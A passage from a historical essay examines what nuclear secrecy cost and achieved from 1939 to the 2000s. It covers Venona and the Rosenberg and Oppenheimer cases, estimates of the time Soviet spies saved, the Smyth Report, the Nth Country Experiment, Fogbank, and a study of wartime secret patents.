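| Fuchs | Decrypted telegrams, 1949 | 14-year sentence; served about nine |
| Hall | Decrypted telegrams, about 1950 | Never charged |
| Greenglass | Gold's confession and decrypted telegrams, 1950 | 15-year sentence |
| Julius Rosenberg | Greenglass's confession and decrypted telegrams, 1950 | Executed, 1953 |
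| Seborer | FBI informant, 1955 | Had left the country in 1951 |
| Koval | FBI, years after he left | Had returned to Moscow in the 1940s |

### What it cost to keep the codebreaking secret

Keeping Venona secret shaped how the public understood atomic espionage for more than forty years. The Atomic Energy Act is not to blame for this, because Venona was an intelligence secret and not Restricted Data. Hatch (2022) explains in *Venona* that the Army gave the FBI the decrypted telegrams on condition that nobody made them public or used them in court. FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and the telegrams were the only direct evidence against him. In 1956 the FBI was still considering whether prosecutors could use such material, according to The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*.

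The Soviet Union knew about Venona long before the American public did. William Weisband, a linguist who worked beside the codebreakers, was a Soviet agent, and so was Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who regularly received translations in Washington from the autumn of 1949. Yet President Truman may never have heard of Venona. Haynes and Klehr think that General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, decided not to tell him for fear of leaks, and Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that anyone else told him. Truman went on dismissing accusations of Soviet espionage as partisan inventions, though the telegrams confirmed some of the accusations.

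Benson and Warner concede that the secrecy had "a political and social price", but do not think it was irrational. The Korean War had begun, and officials were reluctant to give up any codebreaking advantage, even one that Moscow had discovered. That defence is reasonable for the early 1950s but much weaker for later decades, when the telegrams were old, Moscow had long known that the Americans could read them, and new identifications of agents had become rare. The government published the first telegrams only in July 1995. Until then, people who believed the Rosenbergs were innocent and people who believed many more spies had escaped were arguing without the best evidence.

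### The Rosenberg trial

The Rosenbergs went on trial in March 1951 for conspiracy to commit espionage. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* records that the government declassified some Restricted Data about nuclear weapons to prosecute them. But officials still kept secret the telegrams that showed who had spied. The prosecution relied heavily on Greenglass, who had confessed and was cooperating to protect his wife. The judge sentenced both Rosenbergs to death in April 1951, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953.

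The telegrams leave no real doubt that Julius led a spy ring and recruited Greenglass. Ethel's part was much smaller. A telegram of November 1944 reported that she knew about her husband's work. In August 1950, eleven days after her arrest, Gardner wrote in a memo summarising the evidence that because of ill health "she did not engage in the work herself", as quoted in the Rosenberg Fund for Children's *Recently Released Documents*. The National Security Agency released the memo to her sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, in 2024. The most damaging testimony against her was Greenglass's claim about her typing. According to the Rosenberg Fund for Children, he later admitted on camera that he had lied about it under oath to keep his wife from being prosecuted.

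The Nation (2025) treats Gardner's opinion as authoritative and argues that it further clears Ethel Rosenberg of active spying. Haynes and Klehr still consider her an accessory who knew what Julius was doing, assisted him and helped recruit her brother. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because neither reading makes her a principal. Gardner was also interpreting the same telegram that Haynes and Klehr use, and a person could help bring a relative into a spy ring without doing any of its regular work.

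Haynes and Klehr argue that publication would probably have saved Ethel's life and might have saved her husband Julius's. The public would have learned that Greenglass was one of several atomic spies and among the least important, so Julius, who recruited him, would have seemed less important too. The argument is more convincing for Ethel, since the government's own best evidence showed that her role was minor. News of more spies could equally have made the public angrier, so the claim about Julius is speculative.

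### Suspicion after 1950

Fuchs's arrest also hurt people who had not spied. MI5 intercepted the communications of several of his colleagues, including Peierls, whom it had already investigated as a possible source of the leaked documents. Britain introduced "positive vetting", a more intrusive check on people in atomic work, partly to reassure Washington. Kassimeris and Price found that foreign-born and left-wing scientists came under the most suspicion, and that some lost access to classified work. In the United States, Senator Joseph McCarthy made his first major speech about communist infiltration within days of the arrest.

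The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard his case the following spring. The charges covered his prewar association with communist friends and relatives, much of which Groves had known about in 1943, and his opposition to a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They also covered his changing accounts of a conversation in the winter of 1942–43, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused and later reported the approach to Army security, but Haynes notes that giving three versions of the story made people wonder which was true.

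The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, yet voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC's commissioners upheld the result by four to one in June 1954. Secrecy hurt his defence, because the board had studied FBI files that his lawyers, who had no clearance, could not see. In 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the decision, citing an unfair process. Soviet records make the decision look even worse, because they show that Soviet intelligence tried to recruit Oppenheimer from 1941 until 1945, when its New York office reported that he had become hostile.

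### Less secrecy, or better security?

The argument for better security is that much of the failure was avoidable. MI5 had reason to doubt Fuchs, a check of Koval's past could have revealed his years in the Soviet Union, and the Army and the FBI could have shared what they knew. They did remove Hiskey, Weinberg and Kamen once they were watching the right people. No German agent is known to have gotten into the project. Since secrecy only had to delay a rival, each spy kept out would have helped.

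But stricter security had limits too. After 1945 the FBI made the Soviet Union its main target, yet it took almost a decade to find Rudolf Abel, a senior Soviet officer living in New York, and found him only because one of his colleagues defected. Tighter vetting would also have excluded useful people. A rule strict enough to bar Fuchs for his politics would probably have barred Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

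Opponents of secrecy can point out that it took very few spies to defeat it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that they made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's workforce, and two of them independently gave away the same design. Secrecy may have encouraged some of them. Hall told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union should follow the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, argued in a comment on Wellerstein's essay that the spies could tell whom the bomb was eventually meant for because it was being hidden from an ally. That explanation fits Hall better than Fuchs, who was loyal to communism before the bomb project began.

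But sharing the design openly would have given the Soviet Union at once what it otherwise had to steal and verify, so the spies' success does not prove that openness would have been safer. The stolen information did reduce the benefit of secrecy, by however many months or years it saved the Soviets, but it did not reduce the burden secrecy placed on everyone else.

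## How much time did secrecy buy?

Physicists tried to delay a German bomb by withholding their own results before any government asked them to. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep the finding secret. Fermi had answered an earlier suggestion of this kind with "Nuts!", but he accepted the majority's view, and the group asked the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, to hold its papers. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes what Szilard and his friends then proposed abroad. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

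Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments, refused. He doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact promoted by refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and he feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A news release had also misled him into thinking that the important American results had already been published. On 22 April 1939 his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The article led German scientists and a British physicist to alert their governments to uranium.

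A second attempt succeeded a year later. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee of scientists controlled what American laboratories published on fission, without government involvement.

### German graphite

The most important result the physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior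 physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption. The German programme turned to heavy water and never had enough of it.

Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had published a study of Szilard, judged in its *New report* (2015) that his efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project.

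In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute the graphite story. They recalculated Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that his figure for pure carbon was more than twice the true one. But they think he was right about the graphite Germany had. Siemens's best graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons, and it absorbed nearly twice as many as the graphite American firms made for the first reactor. German scientists found the boron in April 1941. In a February 1942 review, the Army acknowledged the problem and concluded that Germany could not in practice make purer carbon. American firms could, because they had an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest wartime priority for the order.

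If that is right, the withheld measurement explains much less. Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading theorist, had predicted a low figure for carbon in 1939, so Fermi's result would only have confirmed his prediction. It might have led the Germans to look for cleaner graphite a year earlier, but Germany was short of the coke needed to make it. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small batch of purer graphite, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons.

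It is even less clear whether the wider secrecy worked against Germany. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that hiding the project from Germany was the main reason for wartime secrecy, but he found almost nothing published on whether it succeeded. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is little proof that the secrecy worked, since German officials may have had reports of the project and not believed them.

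### Flerov and the silent journals

The censorship alerted at least one reader in the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had joined the armed forces, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. David Holloway of Stanford University tells this story in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that the letter alone would have made a difference, and it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, an official of the wartime State Defence Committee, who confirmed receiving the letter. Some Russian accounts treat the letter to Kaftanov as decisive.

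But Moscow already had better evidence than missing articles. According to *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project only on 28 September 1942, after also receiving intelligence about German work. Flerov's case shows that an expert could detect a secret programme from a gap in the literature, but not that his discovery started the Soviet programme.

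### What the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Most attempts to measure the value of secrecy estimate how much later that test would have come without spies.

Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman, said in November 1950 that Klaus Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), Dean told an American magazine that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it. That is a good reason to think Fuchs mattered, but it doesn't show how many years he saved the Soviets. History Today cites a recent estimate of six months to two years, also for Fuchs alone, but doesn't explain its basis.

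According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved two to three years. He supports this with the progress Soviet physicists had made by 1941 and their later work on the hydrogen bomb, rather than with a calculation. The three estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Theodore Hall had passed on the same bomb design as Fuchs, so losing Fuchs alone would have delayed the Soviet bomb less than losing every spy.

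Two later events make Holloway's date plausible. The 1949 bomb copied the American plutonium design, but Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, report that the Soviet Union tested its first "native" design in September 1951. Its enrichment plants also produced their first highly enriched uranium in 1951, and Holloway says a first bomb made with such material would have been a simpler type. Either route might have led to a test at about that time without the stolen design. This is only a rough check, because by 1951 the designers had learned from the first test, and stolen information had also helped with the plants.

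Fuchs had only early, misleading information about the hydrogen bomb, and Holloway found no sign of later leaks. The United States first tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one with similar features in 1955. So the Soviets were about three years behind without useful help from spies, compared with four years on the atomic bomb with a great deal of help. The main difference is that by the 1950s they had a nuclear industry.

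All these estimates measure how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. It is harder to estimate how much secrecy still delayed the Soviet bomb, because that depends on when the Soviet Union would have had one if the United States had published everything in 1945. That might not have been much earlier than 1949, since the Soviet project was short of uranium for much of that time.

### Uranium and factories

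In 1945 the Soviet Union had about five tonnes of uranium and knew of few deposits. General Groves had deliberately made ore hard to buy. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, writes that an Allied trust under Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In occupied Germany, Soviet physicists found a hidden store, which Holloway puts at 100 tons of uranium oxide and Reed and Kramish at 45 tonnes of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, estimated that this uranium saved a year in building the first reactor. Dean's lower estimate of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet project was also a year.

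The Soviet Union then solved its uranium shortage with labour. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people in the project, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it, many in East Germany. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, so the Allied hold on supplies delayed the Soviet project but could not last.

Even with stolen information, the Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, compared with 31 for the United States. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. It was late partly because the process for extracting plutonium worked far worse than its designers had predicted, and chemists had to redevelop it from scratch. At a 1996 conference in the Russian town of Dubna, the retired intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky said that such practical know-how had been much harder to transfer than scientific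 information. Reed and Kramish, who were there, add that the details were virtually impossible to steal.

Groves had foreseen these difficulties. In November 1945 he told the Senate the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Physicists such as Hans Bethe, who guessed about five years, came much closer. Gordin thinks Groves judged the obstacles correctly but underestimated Stalin, who could force an entire economy to serve the bomb project, strip factories from eastern Europe and ignore the needs of civilians. Secrecy also made the forecasts worse. People with more access to classified information tended to give longer estimates, and agencies could not pool what they knew.

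Information mattered most where it helped the Soviet Union get around its uranium shortage. Its ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. But a plutonium bomb is harder to design than a uranium bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that by supplying the design, the spies undermined the Western attempt to control the material.

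### How Kurchatov used the intelligence

Kurchatov first saw the spies' reports in late 1942. He wrote that they let his project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases." But according to an account republished by Libmonster, he called some of their conclusions dubious and wondered why Western physicists preferred another uranium enrichment method over centrifuges.

In March 1943 Kurchatov noticed passing remarks in the stolen reports about a use for uranium-238, the common form of the metal, and he went back to American articles in the *Physical Review* on elements heavier than uranium. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley had published one in June 1940, just before Breit's censorship took hold. It described the first step in making plutonium, though they had not seen the connection with fission. The information had been public for almost three years before Kurchatov realized,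 from the stolen hints, why it mattered.

He could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested lines of research in meetings and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Yuli Khariton, the physicist in charge of the bomb's design, had Fuchs's description, but he and his team still checked all of it. Checking an answer takes less time than finding one, but it still takes good physicists, which the Soviet Union had. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague had used an article that Rudolf Peierls published openly in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium rather than tons. Peierls had used the same article to persuade the British government that a bomb was possible.

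Good information did not bring the Soviet project more resources either. In September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Beria to complain that foreign work was on a vast scale while the state of Soviet work was "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin made the bomb a top priority two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, which no secrecy law could have hidden.

In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version* rejects the claim, while Zhang's *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* ranks foreign information as no less essential than the scientists' work and the state's backing. The scientists and the officers were both defending their own reputations, so Barkovsky's agreement that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems is more credible because he was an intelligence officer.

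### The Smyth Report

The government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Some officials believed that voters in a democracy had to know about such a weapon, and some thought that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. Groves also wanted a clear line between what former employees could and could not discuss. He expected that without an official account, journalists and tens of thousands of project veterans would release information piecemeal, with nobody choosing what to leave out. The report even described the physicists' failed pact of 1939 and the censorship that followed.

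Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems and an introduction to nuclear engineering. They also learned from it how large the American effort had been and which methods had worked. In a book quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Gordin explains that Groves had guarded the most advanced technical details, while his critics worried that a general outline would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. At Dubna, Liya Sokhina, a chemist who had extracted plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, said that the report and secret information had both helped, but that Soviet scientists still had to do the hard and dangerous work of production.

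Soviet secrecy made the Smyth Report more valuable to the Soviet Union. By August 1945 spies had supplied much more detail than the report contained, but Kurchatov could show their material to only a few people. He could give a published book to thousands of newly drafted engineers.

### Britain on its own

The Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from American information in August 1946. A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. William Penney, who led the design work, and several of his colleagues had been at Los Alamos during the war.

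Britain took almost six years from that decision to its test, while the Soviet Union took four from Stalin's order of August 1945. Britain finished later even though its scientists had learned about the American bomb lawfully and firsthand. Its government was short of money, did not drive its economy as Stalin did, and had to build reactors and a chemical plant before it had any plutonium. American secrecy probably delayed Britain most in this industrial work, because British scientists had seen much less of plutonium production than of bomb design. Nobody can say how many years continued cooperation would have saved, but the Act withheld from an ally a bomb design that the Soviet Union already had.

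### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 one of the two American weapons laboratories, at Livermore in California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how well secrecy protected bomb design. The "Nth country" was whichever country might build a bomb next. The laboratory asked two physicists, later joined by a third, to design a bomb using only the open literature. They had recent doctorates and no experience with weapons. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced staff told them what the result would have been. The work ended in 1967 after about three person-years, and the laboratory's experts judged that the design was credible and would probably have worked.

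The physicists had advantages that a poor country might lack, including good training and quick, trustworthy answers to their questions. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and much more had been published by then than in 1945. They also did not have to obtain any fissile material, which had taken most of the Manhattan Project's effort and most of the Soviet project's workforce.

Secrecy delays a rival only if working out the secret takes longer than the rest of the rival's work. A country that needs five years to find uranium and build reactors gains little from a stolen design if its own physicists could produce one in three years. Secrecy about design could have mattered more in 1949, when the Soviet Union had its plutonium ready and, without the stolen American design, might have needed perhaps two more years to develop its own bomb. Secrecy about whether a bomb was possible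 could have delayed governments that had not yet committed to building one, but only until the bombings of August 1945. After that, control of uranium probably held the Soviet Union back more than control of information did.

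## What did secrecy do to scientific and technical work?

The secrecy rules that delayed rivals also restricted the people doing the work. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, which Arvin Quist wrote for the officials who classify American nuclear information, lists ways classification can slow research. Scientists repeat work others have finished, hear less from neighbouring fields and get less criticism of their results, and some talented people avoid classified work. Quist concludes that classification slows progress "in all areas of science and technology".

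Little of this rests on measurement. Quist has good evidence that laboratories in different countries often make the same discovery at about the same time, and he cites studies of how engineers exchange information. Otherwise he mostly quotes scientists and officials, many of whom were arguing for looser rules. He also cites an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, but concedes that nobody has measured such costs well. His most persuasive source is General Groves, who favoured secrecy. In February 1946 Groves told the Senate that scientists do better work the more they know about their own and related fields, and that atomic secrecy was "perhaps in some instances" holding them back, though he thought military security mattered more.

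### The uranium at Oak Ridge

During the war the Oak Ridge plants separated uranium-235 for the bomb. Feynman, then a young physicist on the project, recalled in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were making. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but Oak Ridge kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see why. The Army objected because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but it eventually let him go.

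Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They were astonished when he asked whether it would explode. If enough uranium-235 comes together, a chain reaction starts by itself. In a plant, the likely result is a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, not an explosion like a bomb's. The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. It did not know that water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction.

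Oppenheimer had two groups calculate the safe limits, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the danger worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. As Oppenheimer had told him to, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant.

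Feynman told this story about thirty years later, to an audience he wanted to amuse, and his claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is only his opinion. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* does confirm that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a history from the Y-12 plant, adds that the physicist Dixon Callihan started a research group at Oak Ridge in late 1945 to work out how much uranium the enrichment equipment could safely hold.

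If the story is broadly right, compartmentalization directly caused the hazard. The plant was built in a hurry, but the same people working at the same speed could have avoided the danger if someone had flown in sooner to give them a lecture on what every physicist at Los Alamos knew.

### Talking inside the fence

Oppenheimer allowed much more discussion within Los Alamos than Groves wanted. At a weekly colloquium, people from different groups heard about one another's work. Groves complained that there was too much discussion of the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer defended the meetings as good for morale, according to a history of the laboratory's security from OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office. They agreed that scientists could attend and technicians could not. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago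 laboratory or Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information. Los Alamos therefore became fairly open internally but remained cut off from the other sites, and the trouble at Oak Ridge arose in communication between sites.

The Army assigned young men with engineering ability to run the punched-card machines that calculated how much energy a bomb would release, but told them nothing about what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain the work. The men began working nights, found a way to correct errors without starting over, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

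Knowing the purpose of the work probably helped a good deal, since the men invented several of the improvements themselves. But it can't account for the whole ninefold increase in output, although Feynman gives it all the credit. The previous supervisor had lost interest in the calculations and was playing with the machines, and under Feynman the group also learned to run two or three problems at once.

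The openness weakened security. The colloquium rule kept out machinists such as David Greenglass but let in scientists such as Klaus Fuchs, who did much more damage.

The studies of engineers that Quist cites help explain why conversation matters so much. In open fields, news from outside often reaches a laboratory through one well-connected colleague, called a gatekeeper, who passes it on to the rest of the staff in conversation. In classified fields, information mostly travels in written reports. Even two cleared scientists in the same organisation may be unable to discuss a problem, because one of them has no need to know about it. A report covers only the questions its author expected, and the staff at Oak Ridge did not know enough to ask whether their solution was dangerous.

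The losses when secrecy keeps ideas from passing between fields are harder to document, since nobody can list the ideas that people never had. Quist's examples, such as the use of X-rays against cancer, show that discoveries in one field can have unexpected uses in another, but not that secrecy has prevented any such use. He also reports a claim that the United States greatly increased its lead in computers and microwave electronics after it released wartime research on them in 1946. That is plausible, but the country was also spending heavily on both fields.

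### Fewer people to catch a mistake

Outside scientists can find errors that a project's own staff have missed or have reasons to ignore. Quist's best example is the British navy, which in 1912 and 1913 chose a system for aiming its ships' guns while keeping the competing systems and the selection process secret. The navy picked an inferior system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Few people had been able to compare the systems, and even fewer of them had no stake in the result.

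Quist gives more warnings about secrecy in nuclear work than examples of the harm it did. He quotes the view that secret programmes at the edge of science "stand a very high chance of going wrong". He does not compare the number of errors in classified and open research, which would be hard to do because outsiders cannot check classified work.

### Fusion in three countries

Secrecy is partly meant to make rivals repeat work. Because Fermi's group withheld its graphite measurement, for example, the Germans had to make their own. Secrecy also harms the country that imposes it when its own researchers or allies have to repeat the work, and in an active field that happens quickly. In April 1939, two Soviet physicists reported the same finding about fission neutrons within weeks of the New York and Paris groups. By the end of 1940, people in six countries had started looking into military uses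 of uranium.

The Smyth Report made some allowance for this. According to Quist, one ground for including a piece of information was that fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could have discovered it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Controlled fusion is the clearest nuclear case of duplicated research. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light nuclei in an extremely hot gas, which it would have to hold in place. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on this in secret, partly because the neutrons from a fusion reactor could be used to make plutonium. Physicists in all three countries tried to squeeze the gas with a strong electric current and found that the column of gas bent and broke up. Richard Post in California and Gersh Budker in Moscow independently invented the same kind of magnetic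 trap.

Igor Kurchatov of the Soviet bomb project broke the silence on fusion research in April 1956 with a lecture at Harwell in Britain. He described Soviet experiments in some detail and warned that neutrons from a hot gas did not prove that the hoped-for fusion reaction was heating it. In January 1958 Harwell nevertheless announced that the neutrons from its own large machine, ZETA, probably came from such a reaction. It withdrew the claim in May, after other Harwell physicists had measured the neutrons more carefully. Secrecy does not explain this mistake well, because the Soviet warning had been public for almost two years and Harwell's own staff found the error. Publication did put the claim in front of sceptics abroad, who raised doubts at once.

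Britain and the United States had released nearly all of their fusion research by September 1958, when they and the Soviet Union showed their work at a United Nations conference in Geneva. An international journal followed in 1960 and a regular series of conferences in 1961. The largest benefit of this openness came a decade later. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, but many Western scientists did not believe them. The next year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the result. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and the tokamak became the leading design worldwide. Under the secrecy rules of the early 1950s, the British could not have made that visit, and the Americans would have had little reason to trust a Soviet claim.

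Release did not stop hot gas from escaping from every country's machines, and fusion power stations remained decades away. Governments also found fusion research easier to release because it had produced nothing of immediate military use. So the case is good evidence that openness let researchers compare results and drop weaker designs, but it does not show how much faster a more promising secret programme would move in the open.

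### Who would take the job?

Officials said repeatedly that secrecy kept good scientists away. In 1949 the AEC complained that many of them thought a job in atomic energy would mean working only on classified projects, with little chance to publish. A 1970 Defense Department report included a similar complaint about laboratories that did highly classified work. Quist gives no figures for refusals or resignations, and his sources had policies to defend. The AEC, for example, made its complaint while explaining the advantages of leaving broad areas of research unclassified. Its chairman in the 1950s, Lewis Strauss, made a similar argument for nuclear testing, claiming that the best scientists would leave the weapons laboratories if it stopped.

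During the war, fear of Germany outweighed the drawbacks of secrecy. Robert Wilson, a Princeton physicist, recruited Feynman by telling him the secret, against the rules, because he was sure that anyone who knew it would feel obliged to join. Feynman refused at first, but changed his mind after thinking about Hitler and had a desk on the project by four o'clock that afternoon. Peacetime laboratories could not use that argument to recruit scientists, so the complaints of 1949 and 1970 are believable even without numbers to support them.

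### Fogbank

A secret process can also be lost when the people who know it leave. Fogbank is the code name for a material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge made it in the 1980s, and the government needed more when it began a programme in 2000 to extend the warhead's life. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, this was difficult because the plant had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The old production buildings were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

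The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, recognised the risk from the start. It planned to build a new facility early, practise making Fogbank in the pilot plant in the meantime and develop a substitute for it. The new facility opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules. The agency moved money for the pilot plant to other warheads, and it put off the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year later.

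| Cost of the Fogbank problems | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fixing production | 22 |
| Developing a substitute | 23 |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | 24 |
| Total | 69 |

GAO blames poor management and does not name secrecy as a cause. It points out that the delay in opening the new facility was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, agreed, arguing that bad planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The group had a stake in the question because its opponents were using Fogbank to argue for new weapons and factories, but GAO's account supports its argument.

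Secrecy probably still made recovery harder. No other company or university had made Fogbank, so the agency had nobody outside to ask. The method for making an ordinary industrial material might have survived in textbooks or at a competitor's factory. But the classification rules allowed Y-12 to write the process down and lock the record in a safe. The agency could also have started on a substitute much earlier if the Navy had not preferred the original, which had a record of successful nuclear tests. Fogbank is therefore mainly a case of bad record-keeping rather than secrecy.

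### What happened to secret patents

The best measurements of secrecy's effect on invention come from patents outside the nuclear programme. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret. An order suspended the application, and the applicant could not appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on technologies ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all those still in force.

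Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with open patents would have been misleading. Gross instead relied on differences in how long inventions were secret. Most of the orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents filed in each year with open patents from the same year and technical class, and looked at how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He made the same comparison for about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

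Gross measured follow-on work by counting how often later patents cited each invention. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, inventions kept secret only briefly were cited more. Relative to open patents, secret inventions filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. This suggests that secrecy held back follow-on work for some years but not permanently.

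Firms with a larger share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for firms without government research contracts. Gross cannot be certain whether these firms invented less or only patented less, but he leans towards the first explanation because small firms find it harder than large ones to rely on trade secrets. He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

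The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and in other patents only from 1945, when the orders were ending. Gross finds both costs and a benefit, but he does not try to put a value on either.

Gross's results apply only partly to nuclear research. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret after 1945. Nuclear secrecy could last for decades instead of a few years, and the Atomic Energy Act had removed much of the private market that an inventor could lose. The small firms in his study most resemble private companies outside the nuclear program, such as the four the AEC asked in the 1960s to stop working on gas centrifuges. The nuclear laboratories were more like the firms with government research contracts, for which Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later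 citations. Those firms had a customer for their work and could ask for permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

### Why secret laboratories could still do well

The atomic bomb is the strongest evidence that secrecy did not simply make scientific work worse. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists at Los Alamos designed and made nuclear weapons almost from nothing in less than three years, though he also stresses that their work was one of many parts of the project. The weapons laboratories later built the hydrogen bomb under strict secrecy. Their success shows that good science is possible in secret, but not that secrecy did no harm, because they also had money, urgency and priority access to materials.

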